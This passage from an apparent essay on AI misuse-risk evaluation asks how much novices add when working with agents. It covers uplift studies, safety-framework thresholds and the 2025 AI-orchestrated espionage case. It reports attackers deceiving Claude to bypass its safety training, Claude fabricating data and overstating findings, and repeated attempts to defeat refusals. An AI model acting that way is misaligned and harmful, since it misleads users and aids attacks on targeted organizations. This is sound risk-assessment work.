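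People with high κ may be contributing, or they may just be better at handing the question over to the AI. *Claims of emergence in AI* reports one piece of evidence against pure delegation. The people who gained most on questions the AI can solve also tended to gain most on questions it can't, with a correlation of 0.80 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.96). A talent for delegating should help only on the questions the AI can solve. But effort could produce the same pattern, since a person who tries hard will do better on everything.

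Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. They call this synergy, but they measure it against people working alone, so Vaccaro and colleagues would call it uplift. People could have produced a gain just as large by copying the AI's answers.

A study of novices and agents that used this method would have to give each participant some tasks to do alone and others to do with the agent. The solo tasks would need to be easier than the ones that matter for misuse. If they are so hard that every novice fails all of them, θ_i can't be estimated for anyone, and researchers can't tell whether the people who did well with the agent were simply more able.

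### Twenty people with the same agent

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, October 2026) describes the published experiment that comes closest to changing only the operator. Twenty employees of a large technology company did the same 30-minute task with the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and thought aloud as they worked. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. The researchers classed 12 participants as novices in data science, based on how they rated their own skills and experience, but all 12 had professional careers in technology.

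The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. The agent usually made up a rule for who had left, based on certain columns of the data, and then used the same columns to predict the answer. The model appeared to be over 90% accurate, but it had only predicted the agent's rule.

Two researchers scored the finished work on completeness (whether all the required parts were there) and validity (whether the reasoning held up). They also rated how much each person had led the work on a five-point scale, and tested what people understood afterwards.

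The more a person led, the less complete the result was (a rank correlation of −0.59) and the better that person understood it (+0.73). The way people began shows the pattern:

| How participants planned the work | People | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted in the brief | 9 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and broke up the task | 5 | 18% | 65% |

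Ma and colleagues say in their abstract that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on completeness. The averages in the table fit this claim, but each comes from a few people, and the closest comparison the researchers tested, between people with high and low understanding, showed no significant difference in validity. The scoring may also favor people who built less, because someone who never trained a model couldn't lose points for training a faulty one.

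Experts were only slightly less likely than novices to have the flaw in their work. Of the 15 people who finished training a model, seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts had the flaw, and none of those 11 noticed it. One more faulty model among the experts would have made their rate higher than the novices'. Only two of the 20 participants, both data scientists, showed in their answers that they had noticed or avoided the problem.

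One designer sent only two messages in the session. The first pasted in the brief and asked for a plan, and the second pasted in the brief's requirements and asked whether the result met them. A script could have sent both. The result was 100% complete, but the designer scored 0% on understanding. Another designer spent the session asking thoughtful questions and ended with a completeness score of 0%.

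Completeness ranged from 0% to 100% across the 20 people, in large part because some used the 30 minutes to learn, check or redirect while the agent waited. In preliminary tests, Ma and colleagues had found that the agent, given only the brief, produced by default a solution that looked complete but was flawed. They don't report a success rate for repeated runs of that kind. If they had, the minimal operator might have beaten most of the participants on completeness. In that case, the spread between people would mostly have reflected how much they slowed the agent down.

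The answer could be the opposite for validity. The agent tends to fail by default, so a person who spots the flaw could make a large difference, but few spotted it. A study that scores only whether the required parts are present would find humans easy to replace on this task, while one that scores whether the model works might find a few of them very hard to replace. With one session per person, neither score can distinguish a better operator from a luckier run of the agent.

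The study also gives a reason to rely on logs instead of asking participants how involved they were. Before the session, participants said how they usually divide work with an agent. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. Part of the gap may be because the question was about their normal work and this task was unfamiliar.

### Teams that chose their own side

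A much larger comparison of operators comes from Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. Its three-day capture-the-flag competition in November 2025 had 36 challenges. Of the 1,078 teams that attempted at least one challenge, 120 worked with AI agents under human oversight and 958 worked without AI agents. According to the company's report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams, but the ratio was smaller among teams that placed higher.

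| Teams included | AI teams' solve rate relative to human teams' |
|---|---|
| All | 3.2 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 |

Hack The Box interprets this as a difference between career stages, with AI adding most to what beginners can solve and mainly making elite teams faster. It treats all teams as "early career", the top quarter as "mid career" and the top 5% as "elite". But a team's rank measures how it did in the competition, not what its members knew beforehand. An experienced professional with badly configured software could finish well below a beginner with an excellent agent. Anthropic's link between expertise and success has a related weakness, since it measured both from the same transcript.

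The ratio would also shrink among strong teams even if AI helped them as much as it could. If the best human teams solve 60% of the challenges, an AI team can solve at most 1.67 times as many, because it can't solve more than 100%.

The overall figure is larger than many readers would expect because it is an average of ratios. For each of the 36 challenges, Hack The Box divides the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' solve rate, then averages the results. Suppose there were only two challenges. On the first, 60% of AI teams and 50% of human teams succeed, a ratio of 1.2. On the second, the rates are 5% and 1%, a ratio of 5. The average ratio is 3.1, although the AI teams solved only about 1.3 times as many challenges per team. In the real competition, among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rate was 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

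The company calls this a controlled comparison, and Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* calls it cleaner than comparisons between different years' events, because both sides had the same challenges. However, the report describes no random assignment of teams, so stronger teams may have been more likely to choose agents, which is also a weakness of the CSAW results. Of the AI teams, 87 of 120 solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of 958 human teams, and some of that gap could have existed before any team used an agent.

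Some operators may have made things worse. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops, which Hack The Box linked to weak oversight and unfamiliarity with the tools. Hack The Box's own briefing for security executives does not include the 12.5% figure. The slowdown could reflect poor operators or poor agents, since each team brought its own agents.

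The competition is therefore weak evidence about whether the AI teams needed their humans. All 120 AI teams had a human in the loop, so there was no minimal operator to compare them with. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, so some people without agents beat every AI team, but this doesn't show what the people with agents added. Hack The Box could find out more at a future event by entering a few agents of its own with no human help, then randomly assigning volunteers to run the same agents.

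### Changing the model instead of the person

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried the complementary design in a pilot published in late November. Participants all had eight hours of active human time to make the same script for fine-tuning (giving an existing AI model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. METR designed the pilot to measure uplift for researchers, so it is not evidence about novices.

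People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This estimates the difference between two β_k terms in the mixed model above, expressed in time instead of log-odds. Because the assignment was random, the difference should come from the models, although the one task may happen to suit Fable 5.

The design avoids a problem METR had in earlier trials, which compared developers working with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) warned that it was probably missing data on the most active users of AI. Developers increasingly expected AI to help them, so they were less willing to risk having to work without it, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Such developers have less reason to stay away from a trial in which everyone gets a capable agent. Uplift studies of novices could face the same problem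 as agents become part of ordinary work, since people in the control arm have to give them up.

The speed-up doesn't show how much either group of people contributed. Fable 5 may have needed less help, or it may have made better use of the help it got. Running both models on the same script with a minimal operator would distinguish between these explanations. If Fable 5 were still 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 without the researchers, the improvement would probably have little to do with how people worked with it.

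A study of novices could combine the two designs by giving each participant several tasks, choosing the AI model at random for each task, and also running every combination of task and model with a script. Thirty novices doing four tasks each would give 120 sessions. The researcher could then estimate the difference between the models, the novices' average contribution with each model and, less precisely, the spread between novices. The researcher could also check whether the spread is smaller with the stronger model, as it should be if its results depend less on who is running it.

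## What the novice's share implies for misuse risk

The misuse risk from novices depends on how often they succeed with the agent, how many of them try, and how much harm each success does. Their share of the work helps to predict what would make that risk rise or fall, but it does not measure the risk itself. If a study finds that novices added almost nothing to what the agent did alone, the risk can still be high, because when the agent usually succeeds alone, people who could not do the task themselves only have to start it.

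### A thousand attempts

Suppose 1,000 people each attempt the same harmful task once. Of these, 980 are unskilled and 20 are skilled.

| Group | People | Success rate without the agent | Expected successes | Success rate with the agent | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 980 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 0.50 | 490 |
| Skilled | 20 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 15.8 | | 506 |

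The agent multiplies the expected number of successes by 32. A trial would show nearly the same uplift in both groups, 49 percentage points for the unskilled and 50 for the skilled. But the unskilled account for 480 of the 490 extra successes because there are 49 times as many of them.

Unskilled users would have the same 490 successes if the agent alone succeeded half the time, or if it always failed alone but half of the users supplied something it needed.

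The example holds fixed the number of attempts, the mix of skills and the harm from each success, and assumes nobody stops any of the attempts. The fixed number of attempts is probably the least realistic assumption, because many unskilled people would see no point in trying without the agent. If only 98 of them had tried, there would have been about seven successes without the agent, and the rise to 506 would be 72-fold. But if only 49 unskilled people tried even with the agent, there would be about 40 successes in total, 16 of them by skilled people.

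Someone who only has to start the agent can also run it ten times with little effort. If the runs were independent, a 50% success rate per run would give at least one success 99.9% of the time. Real runs are not fully independent, because an agent that can't do one necessary step will fail every time. Some tasks also allow only one attempt, since a failure alerts the target or uses up the materials.

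### How each role changes the risk

If the unskilled people are triggers, the agent also succeeds 50% of the time with a minimal operator. Skill would then not limit who can succeed, and keeping specialist knowledge from novices would achieve little. The number of successes would depend mainly on who can get the agent, who wants to misuse it, and how well its safeguards work. If safeguards kept the agent from 90% of people in each group, and those people tried without it, expected successes would fall from 506 to about 65, which is still about four times the 15.8 expected if nobody had the agent.

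If novices are essential, the next step is to find out which of their inputs is scarce. Suppose the agent needs one fact that half of the unskilled people know. Those who know it succeed 90% of the time and the rest succeed 10% of the time, which again averages 50%. If a short guide taught everyone the fact, the unskilled would have 882 successes instead of 490. A new model that could find the fact by itself would have the same effect. An input that takes years of practice to learn would hold the success rate down for longer, but only until an agent could supply it.

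Researchers can test whether people can learn the input quickly by giving a written tip to half of the novices, chosen at random. They can test whether software could replace the person by running a replay in which a tool supplies the input. On a dangerous task, the answer would be useful to an attacker, so researchers may have to report that such an input exists without naming it.

Novices can also hinder the agent. Suppose it succeeds 80% of the time alone but only 50% with an unskilled person. From a novice trial, researchers would predict 490 successes among the unskilled, but if those same people left the agent alone, they would have 784. Leaving an agent alone takes little training, so for a worst-case estimate, researchers should use the agent-alone baseline when it is higher than the novices' success rate.

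### Who counts as low-skilled in safety frameworks

AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all have thresholds for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but they differ in how they describe the person being helped.

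| Threshold | Who the model helps | Stated comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | None |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High biological and chemical capability | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
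| Google, first level of uplift for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds both describe someone with some training. Zhang and colleagues' participants with science or engineering backgrounds are closer to that description than those with backgrounds in English or film. A trial of complete beginners could therefore find little uplift even if the people these thresholds describe would gain a lot.

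Measured uplift also depends on what the control arm can use. If the internet of 2026 is more helpful than the tools of 2021, a trial that gives its control arm today's internet will find less uplift than OpenAI's definition implies.

OpenAI's threshold also doesn't specify how many novices the model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an online forum, points out that the threshold could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. For the 980 unskilled people in the example, those shares would mean about 0.1 and 980 expected successes.

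Google's threshold comes closest to the population calculation, because it is based on whether uplift adds expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many people try, and there is little evidence about that. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report* calls such estimates highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are lacking.

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use it to do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred specialists. Novice trials are little help in judging this, because the people using the model are already highly trained and lack the specialist's rare expertise.

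The differences make the companies' conclusions hard to compare. OpenAI treats its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, as having High biological and chemical capability. In July, a Google DeepMind vice president said that the company's models had not reached the critical level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Each company could be right by its own definition. The definitions may also change, since OpenAI is rewriting its framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026).

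### When agent-alone tests can replace novice trials

Some thresholds don't involve a novice. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a high-level goal. Someone who supplies only the goal is close to a minimal operator, so an agent-alone test is the natural way to assess whether a model meets this threshold.

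OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from automated benchmarks and expert-led tests that Astra meets the Critical threshold, provided it has "the right tools and access". An expert who chooses those tools contributes to the result before the run starts, so the result doesn't show that a novice would know how to set up the same test.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to novices, but much of the new evidence for Astra comes from the model answering questions without a human. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four sets of questions about solving laboratory problems. It also draws on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful help from the model), outside testing and earlier laboratory uplift studies.

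| Question set | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal troubleshooting | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra passes three of the four thresholds, but it passes the one for tacit knowledge only if refusals count as correct answers. Counting them that way gives an upper limit on what the model could answer correctly, since it might have got the refused questions wrong. An upper limit suits a worst-case assessment, but it doesn't measure the help a user would get, because a refusal gives the user no answer.

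The questions were also written by experts, who described what went wrong clearly enough for another expert to answer. A novice at a laboratory bench has to notice the problem and know which details to mention, and the chatbots in the Active Site trial did worse when participants asked poor questions. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion. The scores are a good reason to add safeguards as a precaution, but they don't measure how many novices would succeed.

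A high agent-alone score on a realistic task is more informative. RAND found that an agent could solve its security challenges with almost no guidance, which made it much less important to test whether novices could supply the missing skill. Sperisen and colleagues also expect installation to become less of an obstacle, partly because chatbots can help with it. A novice trial would still help estimate how many people can set up the agent and then let it work without interfering.

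A low agent-alone score is much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the agent succeeds only 5% of the time alone because it usually stalls for lack of a fact that many novices know. If novices with the agent succeed 50% of the time, we would expect 490 successes among the 980 unskilled people, but the agent-alone score would predict 49.

OpenAI's framework leaves room for this mistake. If a model stays below the thresholds on automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. Stopping at the automated tests is reasonable if they are much easier than the real task, because a model that fails an easy version will probably fail the hard one. Stopping there is risky if the model fails because it lacks something a person could easily add.

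Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It could therefore use a novice trial, an agent-alone test or both, and would have to explain why that evidence was enough.

### What the 2025 espionage case shows

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and succeeded against a handful. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that humans supplied 10–20% of the total effort.

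The humans' share of the work depends on how it is measured. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a human for five to 20 minutes. If the longer runs also had the longer reviews, the humans accounted for only about 3–5% of the total working time.

These percentages don't show whether the operation needed the humans' decisions. People chose the targets, approved the move from one stage to the next, and decided which data to take. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused a proposal, so it's unclear whether a script could have given the same approvals or whether a single refusal saved the operation.

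Other human contributions look harder to replace. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the operators had to check its results. They had also built the software that divided the work among several copies of Claude, and they had to deceive the model to get past its safety training. Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, not any planning or checking done elsewhere, so its estimate of the humans' share of the whole operation may be too low.

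The estimate has also met with skepticism, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Anthropic did, describing Anthropic's report as documenting a "fully automated" attack with limited human intervention. But Anthropic describes human approvals at several points and calls the model's false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

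In the population example, this case belongs in the row for skilled people. It shows that a well-resourced group could hand most of its routine work to an agent, which might let it attack more targets. If human effort were the only limit and the total work per target stayed the same, cutting the human share to 10–20% would allow five to ten times as many attempts. The example leaves out this effect because it fixes the number of attempts.

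Anthropic also says that less experienced and less resourced groups can now potentially carry out attacks of this kind. That may be true, especially with newer models, but it doesn't follow from the 80–90% figure. The remaining 10–20% could include the only parts that a novice can't do.

### From a study to real misuse

Physical work limits how far results from computer tasks apply. Suppose a project has a computer-based stage and a hands-on stage, and an agent raises a novice's success rate on the first from 10% to 90%. If the novice still completes the hands-on stage only 5% of the time, overall success rises from 0.5% to 4.5%. The risk is nine times as high but still far below 90%. An agent without laboratory equipment can't complete the hands-on stage alone, so the agent-alone baseline for the whole project is zero. The novice is then essential for the physical work, and researchers have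 to compare people with different skill levels to find out whether that work requires any skill.

Most cybersecurity tests use passive targets, which don't respond to an attack. Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may also be strengthening defenders, which attack-only tests leave out. A trigger who does well against a passive target could do badly once defenders notice and respond. Knowing when to change plans or stop might then become a scarce human skill, unless the agent can make those judgments too.

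Safeguards can change the novice's role as well. OpenAI measures a model's full capability by testing a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. Someone who is only a trigger with that version may need considerable skill to get the same help from the public one. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around cyber refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But a high refusal rate for single requests isn't enough to stop a persistent user. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards may block the answer or lead the company to close the account.

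One company's safeguards also matter less if people can get similar help elsewhere. When Google assesses the remaining risk, it considers this and how often people have attempted similar misuse before. But those attempts date from when success usually required more skill. If agents lead more people to try, the historical rate will underestimate future attempts.

Trial participants have different motives from people who intend harm. A volunteer may give up after a frustrating afternoon, while a determined attacker may keep going for months and learn from each failure. Other people might like the idea of an attack but never start one. RAND attributed part of the early gains in its chatbot trial to motivation, so easier first steps might turn some of these people into attackers. A trial that assigns everyone the same task can't measure this effect, because participants don't choose whether to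 start.

The largest difference between a study and real misuse may be the task brief, which usually specifies the goal, the available resources and when the task is finished. Anthropic found that people make most of the planning decisions in ordinary coding sessions, but whoever writes a detailed brief makes many of those decisions in advance. A novice who seems to be only a trigger in the study might never have formed a workable plan alone.

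In the greenhouse example, the brief "Repair this file so that I can plot the temperatures" already supplies much of the plan, because it assumes that the sensor data matter and that the file is damaged. A person who knew only that the tomatoes had died would first have to think of checking the temperatures. An agent might also suggest this, and then the person's lack of a plan would not be an obstacle. Researchers can test this by giving some novices the full brief and others only the final goal, and running the agent alone with each version. If novices succeed less often with only the goal but the agent alone does not, the novices are probably getting in the way of an agent that can plan for itself. If both succeed less often, the brief was supplying something that neither could easily replace.
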